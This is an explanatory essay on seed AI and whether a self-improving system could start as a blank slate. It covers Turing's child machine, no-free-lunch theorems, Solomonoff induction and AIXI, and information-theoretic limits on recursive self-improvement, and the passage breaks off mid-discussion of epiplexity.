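# Seed AI and the blank slate: how much must be built into a self-improving system at the start

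## What is a seed AI, and what would it mean for one to start blank?

A seed AI is an AI program that can improve its own design and so become far more capable than it was at the start. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, says such a program would probably have very little intelligence at first, and that the difficulty lies in "creating adequate starting conditions". People disagree about how much those conditions must include.

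The tabula rasa (Latin for "blank slate") assumption is the claim that a learning system can start with almost no built-in content and acquire the rest from experience. Philosophers argued over this claim about human minds long before computers existed. In AI it goes back to 1950, half a century before the literature on seed AI.

### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a test for machine thinking in which an interrogator questions a hidden human and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. At the end of the paper, he considered how to build a machine that passes. Writing out an adult mind by hand looked slow. He guessed that the program would need about a billion binary digits of storage, and he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that pace, sixty people would need fifty years (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion),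 provided they discarded none of their work.

Turing proposed programming a child's mind, a simple child machine that a teacher would then educate into an adult mind. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, and that a programmer has to supply only the state at birth. He hoped that this would be little, because he supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook from the stationer's: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) estimates that the teaching would take part of one adult's time over twenty years, less than one per cent of the effort of programming an adult mind directly. But the child machine saves that effort only if a child's brain really does start almost empty, and Turing gave no evidence for that, writing only "presumably" and "our hope".

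Turing suggested teaching the machine with rewards and punishments. It would become less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. Computer scientists now call this reinforcement learning. A program, called the agent, tries something, and a rule called the reward function gives its behaviour a numerical score. The agent's learning rule then makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The reward function contains no instructions for getting a high score, so the agent has to find out how by trying. Turing built one small machine on this principle and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

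He also saw that if the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders.

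Turing described two options for what the child machine should contain before its first lesson. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference built in, and he remarked that opinions may vary. Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Turing considered programming everything, learning from blank sheets, and learning with the help of logic and background knowledge, and that he recommended using background knowledge. That goes somewhat beyond the text. Turing clearly thought that reward alone conveyed too little to the machine, but he did not commit himself on how much structure to build in. He also did not choose between starting with an abstract activity such as chess and starting with good sense organs and lessons in English; he thought people should try both. Roboticists later pursued the approach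 based on sense organs. Proudfoot (2017), in *Child machines*, describes their ambition as a machine that can point, smile and recognise its carer's face, as an infant does.

### From a child that learns to a seed that redesigns itself

Turing asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules already determine how it will react to anything that might happen to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules and leaves the underlying ones fixed. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change without changing it. The human experimenter would change the underlying rules by teaching one child machine, seeing how well it learned, and then building another. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution,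 because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a remedy.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked in Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, described how machines could improve without a human experimenter. His short argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which Bostrom (2014) reprints in full in *Superintelligence*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and those could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile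 enough to show people how to keep it under control.

The philosopher David Chalmers starts from this argument in *The Singularity*, and Scientific American offers it as one reason some people think superintelligence could be close. To yield an explosion, the argument also needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the premise that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine. Otherwise, the improvements may shrink until they hardly matter.

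Good's argument also begins with a machine that already outdoes every human, so it leaves open how modest a program could start the process. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes a passage by John von Neumann, published in 1966, that comes closer to that question. Von Neumann thought that automata above a critical size can build others more complex and more capable than themselves, while below that size the process degenerates. If self-improving programs also have a critical size, it determines how much a seed needs at the start.

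The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a critic of blank-slate thinking about AI. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) takes as its default case a single seed AI "designed for self-improvement" that becomes superintelligent. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, later compared the seed AI with Turing's child machine. A child machine, as Bostrom understands it, has a more or less fixed architecture and develops by filling it with content. A seed AI can also improve the architecture itself, a job Turing gave to the experimenter. At an early stage it might do so by trial and error, by gathering information or with help from its programmers; later it would have to understand its own workings well enough to engineer new algorithms. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to Bostrom's book, defines a seed AI as "a modest AI which can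 bootstrap into an impressive AI".

Plenty of ordinary software alters itself without being a seed AI. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection, but this doesn't make them better at anything else. Yampolskiy calls this self-modification. Other programs tune their own settings against a fixed measure of success, and their gains usually diminish. Yampolskiy reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that improves its own ability to improve and that may replace its whole original algorithm, perhaps several times.

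Writers disagree about how much help a seed AI may have. LessWrong's definition requires a program that rewrites its source code without human intervention, while Bostrom allows programmers to help in the early stages. This affects what "blank" can mean, because a nearly empty program that a team of engineers corrects every week has much more to draw on than its own code.

### What a system can contain before it learns

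"Blank" is hard to define because a system can have five kinds of content before it starts learning. Architecture is how the system's parts are arranged, including what it takes in, what it can store, and how one part feeds another. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the system in response to experience. Knowledge is the facts and skills the system already has. Goals are whatever the system works towards, including any reward function its makers have written. The training environment is the world, real or simulated, in which the system gets its experience. It lies outside the program, but somebody has to choose it, and that choice shapes what the system learns.

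A mind's architecture and its content can differ enormously in size. Yudkowsky gives the example of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that lays down memories. Human genes hold a limited amount of information for wiring it up, but it then stores memories for a lifetime. He calls the architecture bounded and the content open-ended. A newborn brain could therefore hold no memories and still have an elaborate design.

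Chess is a simpler example of the same point. One program could learn the game by self-play, generating its own experience by playing against copies of itself, while another could follow rules its programmer wrote and never learn.

| Initial content | Program that learns by self-play | Program with hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A network of adjustable numbers that takes in an 8 × 8 board | A search through possible moves and a formula for scoring positions |
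| Learning rule | Adjusts the numbers after each game | None |
| Knowledge | No openings, no piece values, no human games | Openings, piece values, endgame tables |
| Goals | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | Reach the position with the highest score |
| Training environment | A simulator that enforces the rules of chess, with copies of itself as opponents | None |

The self-play program is blank in the sense that it starts with no knowledge of chess strategy. But its programmer still built in a representation of the board, the goal of winning, and an environment where every move is legal and every game ends with a clear result. The program with hand-written rules starts with a lot of chess knowledge but has no learning rule.

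Turing's point about narrow channels shows how much the program depends on its simulator. A game has three possible results, so its score carries at most about 1.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and the scores of a thousand games carry at most about 1,600 bits. The program has to learn everything else about chess from the positions and legal moves that the simulator produces. Without the simulator, the system would be much blanker, but it would very probably never learn chess.

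Some initial content is harder to spot because it is only a preference. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well. Given the numbers 2, 4, 8, most people expect 16 because each number is double the last. But the formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and its next value is 14. Both rules fit the three numbers, so a learner that predicts 16 is relying on something it had before it saw them. A designer can write such a preference as a prior, which assigns probabilities before any numbers arrive, say 90 per cent to doubling and 10 per cent to the formula. In the chess network, the bias might lie in the architecture. If the network handles every corner of the board in the same way, a pattern it learns in one corner carries over to the other three. Hall says that a stronger bias makes learning faster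 and more effective but narrows what the system can learn.

Present-day language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise a further difficulty because it is unclear which stage of their training counts as the start. Pretraining comes first, and teaches the model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by humans. Reinforcement learning usually follows. Before pretraining, the model's adjustable numbers are close to random and it contains no knowledge. Afterwards it has absorbed a large part of what people have written down. An engineer who used a pretrained model as a seed would therefore start with a great deal of knowledge, even though nobody typed it in. Someone who counted from before pretraining would still have to list the text, as the training environment the model's makers chose.

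Before such models existed, Sammut (2013) drew a related contrast in *The Child Machine vs the World Brain* between Turing's child machine, which learns step by step from a trainer or from its own trial and error, and H. G. Wells's "World Brain", a permanent store that would open all human knowledge to everyone. In Sammut's account, machine learning research began with the child machine and had recently moved towards organising the world's knowledge. Pretraining on human text is closer to the World Brain, while self-play is closer to a child machine that learns without a trainer.

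### Three claims under one name

Someone who holds that a seed AI could start blank may mean any of the following:

1. A system can learn what it needs to know about the world from almost nothing.
2. A system can acquire good values from experience, without anyone writing them in.
3. Designers get better results when they build in less.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. If the self-play program reached master strength, that would support the claim about knowledge, at least for chess, but it would have no bearing on the claim about values, because the programmer supplied the aim of winning. Conversely, a system might need a lot of built-in knowledge about people before it could learn anything from them, and then learn all its values by watching them and asking questions.

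A seed AI could start blank about values in some respects and not in others. Yudkowsky separates three tasks in building an AI that benefits people: getting it to make a particular decision correctly, getting it to learn what good decisions are, and getting it to want to learn this. A designer could leave out every specific moral judgement and still build in the wish to acquire them. Value learning, which means designing a system to infer what it should value from evidence instead of giving it a list, works in roughly this way. The system starts without knowing which things are good, but much of how it finds out is built in. In *Superintelligence*, a short text on his website with the same title as his book, Bostrom writes that humanity's future might one day depend on initial conditions that people create, such as the goal architecture of a seed AI.

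The claim about design is a comparison, so it needs different evidence. One success by a nearly blank system would show that such a system can work. To show that designers do better by building in less, somebody would have to compare a nearly blank system with a fuller design given the same computing power and time. The blank system might eventually learn everything but take a thousand times as long, in which case the claim about knowledge would be true and the advice to designers would be bad. Or it might be that every learner needs some built-in assumptions, but designers still tend to put in too many.

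## Can anything learn without built-in assumptions?

A learner with no inductive bias cannot generalise. It can repeat the answers it has seen, but it has no grounds for preferring one answer to another in a new case. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in 1980, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. A learner could start with a list of every possible rule, cross off those its examples contradict, and judge each new case by a majority vote of the rest. But because the list contained every possible rule, each remaining rule that gives yes for the new case has a counterpart that gives no and matches it on every other case, so the vote is always tied.

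### Eight bowls of oatmeal

The tie is easy to check in a small case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use the example of bowls of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or fresh. Three features with two values each give 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule for telling tasty bowls from the rest labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

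Suppose the learner has tried five kinds of bowl. All four hot ones were tasty, and the cold, bright, fresh one was not. Each answer halves the number of rules that still fit, so five answers leave 256 ÷ 32 = 8 rules. These rules disagree only about the three kinds the learner has not tried.

| Rule that still fits | Cold, bright, reeking | Cold, dull, fresh | Cold, dull, reeking | Mistakes if the learner answers "not tasty" each time |
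|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty | 0 |
| 2 | tasty | not tasty | not tasty | 1 |
| 3 | not tasty | tasty | not tasty | 1 |
| 4 | not tasty | not tasty | tasty | 1 |
| 5 | tasty | tasty | not tasty | 2 |
| 6 | tasty | not tasty | tasty | 2 |
| 7 | not tasty | tasty | tasty | 2 |
| 8 | tasty | tasty | tasty | 3 |

Rule 1, that only hot oatmeal is tasty, and rule 8, that all oatmeal is tasty unless it is cold, bright and fresh, fit the five tastings equally well, though most people would choose rule 1. Each untried bowl is tasty under four of the eight rules and not tasty under the other four. Every set of guesses produces the same spread of mistakes across the rules, only in a different order. If the eight rules are equally likely, every learner therefore gets half the untried bowls wrong on average, the same as it would by tossing a coin.

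### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved the general result in the 1990s and published it as *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996). Take a finite set of inputs and a finite set of labels, and any training set d that leaves some inputs out. Assume that every function from inputs to labels is equally likely to be the true one. Score a learner by the share of unseen inputs that it labels wrongly. Then for any two learning algorithms A and B,

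expected error of A, given d = expected error of B, given d.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a short proof that if all functions are equally likely, no algorithm can predict the labels of unseen inputs better than chance. Under that assumption, the training labels carry no information about the label of an unseen input. With k possible labels, each has probability 1/k whatever the learner has observed, so every algorithm has an expected error of (k − 1)/k, which is one half for two labels and nine tenths for ten.

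The theorem covers every algorithm, including perverse ones. Practitioners often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the data and pick the algorithm that predicts it best. Under the theorem's premise, this works no better than anti-cross-validation, which picks the algorithm that predicts the held-back data worst.

Most critics attack the premise that all functions are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under this premise, a green sky tomorrow is as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the premise amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert does not believe that the premise describes the real world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he treats the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and emphasizes that an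 algorithm does well to the extent that it suits the problems it meets. Knowing that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to determine which algorithm suits them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert to justify weighting all functions equally. But they accept a weaker claim that doesn't depend on this weighting. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another data-only algorithm does well. This rules out a strictly blank learner that succeeds wherever success is possible. On their account, many standard algorithms avoid this problem because they take a model as a second input, meaning a set of candidate rules that an engineer thinks suitable for the task. A seed AI working without engineers would have to get its model from somewhere else.

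A system cannot avoid the need for built-in assumptions by learning a suitable bias from earlier tasks, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If each whole task counts as one data point, then predicting the next task is also a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies. In their toy model of evolution, each creature computes a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18, and a daily test kills every creature that fails to return the number it receives. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all survivors return those three numbers correctly. But if the original population was an even sample of all possible functions, only one survivor in 19 passes the next test, exactly the rate expected by chance.

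In their view, real evolution did better because it did not start from an even sample. Molecules form simple computing circuits more readily than complicated ones, so simple functions were common from the beginning. On this account, evolution had a bias before there were any genes, which undercuts the common argument in the blank-slate debate that evolution produced intelligence from nothing.

### A single bias towards simplicity

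If one general bias were enough for everything, the defender of a nearly blank seed could concede that some bias is necessary without weakening their position much. Simplicity is the obvious candidate. People choose "only hot oatmeal is tasty" over most of the alternatives because it is shorter, and scientists have long followed Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence.

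Ray Solomonoff turned this advice into mathematics in 1964. His method, Solomonoff induction, predicts the next bit of a sequence as follows:

1. Choose a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program written in its language.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for every bit.
3. Discard every program whose output does not begin with the bits observed so far.
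4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that continue with a 1, and divide by the total weight of those that fit the observed bits. The result is the probability that the next bit is 1.

Suppose the sequence so far is 010101. A 20-bit program might print that pattern forever, while a 50-bit program prints it a million times and then switches to zeros. Both programs fit the sequence so far, but the shorter one has 2³⁰ (about a billion) times the weight.

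A standard way to score a predictor is to add up the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to each bit that occurred, so lower totals are better. Solomonoff induction's total is guaranteed to exceed that of any computable predictor by no more than roughly the length of that predictor's program. If the best predictor of a sequence takes 1,000 bits to write down, Solomonoff induction, which doesn't know that predictor in advance, will score at most about 1,000 bits worse in total, even if the sequence runs forever.

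*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction (2011)* presents this as evidence that general learning is possible if the world has some structure, even if no one specifies what kind. Wolpert replies that such arguments merely rest on a different prior, one that favours short programs, and that this is consistent with his theorem. Both points hold, since Solomonoff induction has a bias but that bias can be described in a few lines.

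How much that bias helps is less clear. Lattimore and Hutter prove that when simple problems are more likely, some algorithm has an expected error below one half, but they call this result "extremely weak" because it doesn't show how far below. They also give an example in which preferring simplicity leads to errors. There are sixteen inputs, from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is always the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight inputs finds that every label is zero. The simplest rule is probably "always zero", which is wrong for the other eight. Choosing the training inputs at random would very likely have avoided the mistake. So even an ideal learner depends on the examples it gets, which are part of its initial content if somebody chose them.

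A more basic obstacle is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no general procedure can determine what every program will eventually print. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adapts an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that a cleverer design cannot solve this problem. For any predictor that a computer can run, a simple program can generate a sequence in which each bit is one the predictor rated no more likely than the other. The predictor never learns this sequence. Every real seed AI will therefore be unable to learn some patterns that another program could predict perfectly.

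### The reference machine is a choice too

The length of a program depends on the language, so a designer has to choose a reference machine before "simple" means anything. The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Write K_U(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x on machine U, which is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. For any two universal machines U and V,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

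where c is the length of a translator that lets U run programs written for V. The constant c does not depend on x. Changing the machine therefore changes every complexity by a limited amount, and the same goes for the total penalty that Solomonoff induction can incur.

But the limit can be very high. Sterkenburg notes that for two fixed machines, the difference per bit shrinks to nothing as the sequence grows, but for a fixed sequence, the difference can be arbitrarily large, depending on which machines are chosen. A translator of 10,000 bits hardly matters to a learner that will see a billion bits, but it can matter more than all the evidence to one that has seen only 500. Someone could even design a machine whose shortest program computes rule 8 for oatmeal, and on that machine Occam's razor would recommend rule 8. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor (2026)* concludes that "the choice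 of language is part of the inductive bias".

Sterkenburg goes further and doubts that simplicity is what makes these predictors reliable. Mathematicians can define exactly the same family of predictors without mentioning program length. The predictors are reliable in the long run because they give every computable hypothesis some weight, however small. On that view, favouring short programs mainly affects how soon the learner gets things right. For a seed AI with limited time and computing power, though, that speed could decide whether it ever starts to improve itself.

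### How a bad prior can stop an agent from exploring

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, to an agent called AIXI that also acts. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI is an idealisation that no computer can run, but it is probably the purest design for a nearly blank agent.

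Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no invariance theorem protects AIXI from a bad choice of reference machine. Their main example is what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward for ever after any other action. On a suitably chosen machine, this "hell" environment has a very short program, so AIXI initially assigns it a probability close to 1.

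While AIXI does nothing, the hell environment and the normal mixture of environments predict exactly the same observations, so no experience can weaken its belief in hell. It could test the belief only by acting, which it expects to be disastrous. The construction gives hell a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the normal mixture a weight of ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number the designer chooses. For ε = 0.01, AIXI is 99 per cent sure of hell. Even if acting would earn the maximum reward in a normal environment, its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), a little under 0.01. AIXI therefore continues to do nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

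In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing would get about half right.

A small change to the prior is enough to cause this. Leike and Hutter calculate that the bad machine can run all the ordinary machine's programs with −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. This would barely affect a pure predictor, because seven bits of bad prior add only about seven bits to its lifetime penalty, and its data don't depend on its beliefs and will correct them. But the data of an agent, such as a seed AI that acts in the world, depend on what it does, so a bad prior can keep it from getting the evidence that would correct it.

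Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, and nobody is likely to build one by accident. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine, and they report that one attempt to find one failed because the distribution it required does not exist. Forcing the agent to explore partly helps. A variant called BayesExp eventually does as well as possible on average, whichever machine its designer chose, but only by taking actions that it predicts will be extremely damaging or dangerous.

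### What real data and real networks look like

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that the problem is much milder in practice than the theorems suggest, because real data are simple and neural networks already favour simple answers.

They first restate the theorem in terms of compression. If the labels in a large dataset are random, a classifier can beat guessing only by about as much as its own program can store of the labels, so a classifier of limited size loses its advantage as the dataset grows. But using trained networks as compressors, they shrank the real labels of most of the tables they tried, and of two standard image collections, to well below the size of random labels.

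The researchers also tested whether a bias meant for one kind of data helps with another. They took tables of data on topics such as airline delays and advert clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and gave the images to networks designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated, so the design should have been a handicap. The networks still predicted well, and a mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of their solutions accounted for nearly all of their accuracy.

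Goldblum and colleagues also measured how language models treat number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of human text, so this result alone is weak evidence about blank systems. A more relevant experiment used GPT-2, an earlier model, with its adjustable numbers still at their random starting values. These untrained networks also produced simple, repetitive ten-bit sequences far more often than complicated ones. They had not learned from any data, so the preference must come from the architecture and the way engineers set the starting values.

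This is good evidence that an untrained network can have a useful bias, but weaker evidence that the bias is enough. Repeating patterns of ten bits are much simpler than physics or English, and training on text strengthened the preference for simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, fail on some simple recursive problems because they do a limited amount of computation on each input.

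Work published in 2026 has tried to explain where the preference for simplicity comes from. Engineers commonly penalise large weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) during training, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity (2026)* argues that this penalty is already a strong prior for short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a related result but say it is not yet clear whether practical training methods minimise the quantity in question. They also describe an experiment in which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network only on the output of random programs and got it to approximate Solomonoff induction. The sceptics are not persuaded that simplicity explains why such networks succeed. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* says that no known theorem links the simplicity of an individual model to how well it generalises, and treats the preference as one more substantive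 assumption about the world.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose solving the problem of the reference machine by measuring simplicity from the learner's "information vantage point", everything the learner can already reach, such as its disks and the web. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but the command that downloads it is short, so *Hamlet* is simple for a learner with internet access. They prove that a predictor can beat Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks. An engineer can give the system all the information she has, but she cannot create more, and neither can the system by rewriting itself. This settles which language to use, but it means giving up the blank slate, because the best learner on this account starts with access to everything its makers know.

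### How many bits?

The theorems rule out a bias of zero bits but don't establish how many bits a learner needs, and practical estimates depend on what is counted. Goldblum and colleagues point out that 280 characters of code, or 2,240 bits at eight bits per character, are enough to specify an image-recognition network that was close to the best of its day. That count excludes PyTorch, the large library of ready-made neural-network parts that the code relies on, and the labelled images the network still needs to learn from. Leaving out the library makes the seed look smaller, as choosing a convenient reference machine does.

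They also calculate how reliably data can choose the design. Picking the best of 100 million candidate models takes about 27 bits of information. With 20,000 held-back examples, the chosen model's measured error would be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error, with more than 99 per cent confidence. The calculation assumes that future cases come from the same source as the held-back ones. It also starts from a given list of models, and somebody has to make sure that the list includes a good one.

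## How far can a small seed get by rewriting itself?

A seed AI needs some built-in assumptions before it can learn anything, but it might make up for a poor start by rewriting its own code. Hall reports that by 2007 many AI researchers called this hope the bootstrap fallacy, because one learning program after another had improved for a while and then stopped at a disappointingly low level.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. If it rewrote its own code, it might run 20 per cent faster after the first round and another 3 per cent faster after the second. After a few more rounds it would gain nothing, because it can remove only the waste that its methods detect, and those methods stay the same.

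Animals seem to reach a limit too. Hall points out that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. Human learning also slows down, and most adults settle into a stable understanding of the world. So no known individual mind improves itself at an ever faster rate.

Hall nevertheless rejects the charge, because all these examples may lie below some threshold. The scientific community is the counterexample. A single scientist can spend a lifetime stuck with the wrong assumptions, but others try different ones, and over the centuries science has replaced its basic ideas several times with no obvious upper limit. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but only once there is a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

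This is a fair reply to the claim that no machine could improve itself without limit, but it doesn't help the case for a small seed, because science began with human brains and has always depended on experiments. Hall's other example, evolution, has a similar weakness. If evolution were an ordinary computer search, it should have stalled at single-celled life. It went further, but it took place across a whole planet.

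### The information limit

A mathematical argument seems to show that a small program sealed off from the world must stay small, as measured by its Kolmogorov complexity (also called algorithmic information).

Take a program of L bits on a computer with no input and no source of randomness, and let it run for t steps. It may rewrite itself as often as it likes. Anyone who wants to reproduce the exact contents of the computer's memory at that point needs only three things:

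1. the original program, which takes L bits;
2. the number t, which takes about log₂ t bits to write in binary;
3. a simulator that runs any program for a stated number of steps, which takes some fixed number of bits c.

Together these form one description of the memory's state, s, so the shortest description cannot be longer:

K(s) ≤ L + log₂ t + c,

give or take a few bits to mark where the number t ends. Since 2⁶⁰ is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, a run of 10¹⁸ steps adds roughly 60 bits. At a billion steps a second, that run would last about 32 years, and another 32 years would add one more bit. A seed of a million bits would finish with at most about 1,000,060 bits of algorithmic information (plus c), even if it had filled a warehouse of disks with new code.

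Someone who wants only part of the memory, such as the latest version of the program, must also state where that part begins and ends. The computer changes at most one memory cell per step, so each address takes at most about 60 more bits.

The logarithm appears because a counter that has reached n takes only about log n bits to write down. *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the example of a string of n zeros, which a short loop can print given only n. In 2008 Peter de Blanc used a counter to correct a common overstatement of the limit, that no machine can build a machine with more algorithmic information than itself. In his example, quoted in *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008; RSI is recursive self-improvement), a machine copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in the copy, and each copy does the same. The descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines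 have no more algorithmic information than the first, so some descendant must have more. But the millionth copy needs only about 20 bits for its model number, and the number doesn't make the copy better at anything.

### Mahoney's self-improving programs

Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, turned this limit into a model of self-improvement. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he asked for a simulation in which agents make themselves more intelligent without help. He ruled out random changes selected by an outside test, as well as any outside information on how to improve.

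Yampolskiy summarises the formal version, which dates from 2010. A goal is a function G that scores every possible output. A program has that goal if its score never falls as its running time increases and always eventually rises again. Program Q improves on program P if both have the goal, Q outscores P at some running time, and P does not end up permanently ahead. A program P₁ is recursively self-improving if, given the special input −1, it prints a program P₂ that improves on it, P₂ prints a P₃ that improves on P₂, and so on for ever.

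Anyone who has P₁ and the number n can rebuild the nth program. The algorithmic information in Pₙ therefore grows no faster than log n, and the millionth generation contains at most about 20 bits more than the first, plus a constant. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such systems could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The definitions are too permissive to support a strong conclusion about intelligence. Suppose the goal is to print a large number. If P₁ prints its running time, P₂ prints twice its running time and P₃ prints three times its running time, the series satisfies the definition, though no program in it has learned anything. Mahoney called the program he wrote to go with an early draft "rather trivial".

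The model is also too narrow. In a message quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Mahoney says that self-improvement uses no external information that was unavailable at the start. This definition excludes machine learning, human education and evolution. Most people now use the term more loosely. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reports that everyone takes it to mean feedback in which what models can do affects how models improve, though some reserve it for strong feedback. A system that reads new data or runs experiments could qualify under either usage, and Mahoney's limit would not apply to it.

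### Getting better without gaining information

Even for a sealed program, the limit restricts ability only if greater ability requires more algorithmic information. Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* that it doesn't. Adding random bits to a program increases its algorithmic information as fast as possible but doesn't make it any smarter. McCabe makes the converse point that a billion personal computers have little more algorithmic information than one but can do far more thinking.

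Chess shows the gap between describing a solution and computing it. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program can search every line of play to the end and choose the best move. Together, the rules and the program completely describe perfect chess. But if each side has about 30 choices per move and a game lasts 40 moves a side, there are 30⁸⁰, or about 10¹¹⁸, lines to search. A computer checking 10¹⁸ lines every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶.

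A seed that contains the rules of chess and the search program therefore already has perfect chess in the sense of algorithmic information, but it cannot play a decent game in the time available. If it spends a year learning which positions tend to win and stores the results, it may play very well in seconds. Its algorithmic information has hardly changed, but it can do much more in the same time.

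Taking time into account also resolves a puzzle that Yampolskiy presents as an attempt at a formal proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. The argument is that if a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a problem it could not solve before, then the original could solve the problem after all, by rewriting itself, so it has not improved. *Complexity and Intelligence* compares this kind of reasoning to the claim that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". A program that cannot solve a problem in an hour might still spend a year writing one that solves it within an hour.

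Yudkowsky accepts that a sealed system has a mathematical ceiling. No program can work out, for every other program, whether it eventually stops. Answering this for all programs up to a larger size requires more algorithmic information, though that alone is far from sufficient. But the ceiling could be extremely high. He imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves, builds computers and does mathematics for trillions of years. By this measure, all of that civilisation's knowledge would count as 400 bits. The thought experiment shows that a small sealed program need not remain stupid, but it assumes unlimited computing power, which no real seed will have.

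### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Algorithmic information ignores computing time, so it is a poor measure of what a real learner gains from a computation. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing time can find in data.

For data X and a time limit T, consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit. Choose the one that minimises

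|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the actual data given the program's predictions. For the program with the smallest total, the first term is the epiplexity of the data and the second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

A thousand coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a very short one that gives every sequence the same probability. All thousand bits remain unpredictable. A thousand alternating zeros and ones also have little epiplexity, because the program is again short, and only the first digit is uncertain. High epiplexity requires data with many regularities that take a long program to capture.

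Finzi and colleagues tested how much structure a simple computation can create. They used rows of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell according to whether it and the cells immediately to its left and right were on or off just before. Those three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify a complete rule. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps and trained language-model networks to predict the final row from the first.

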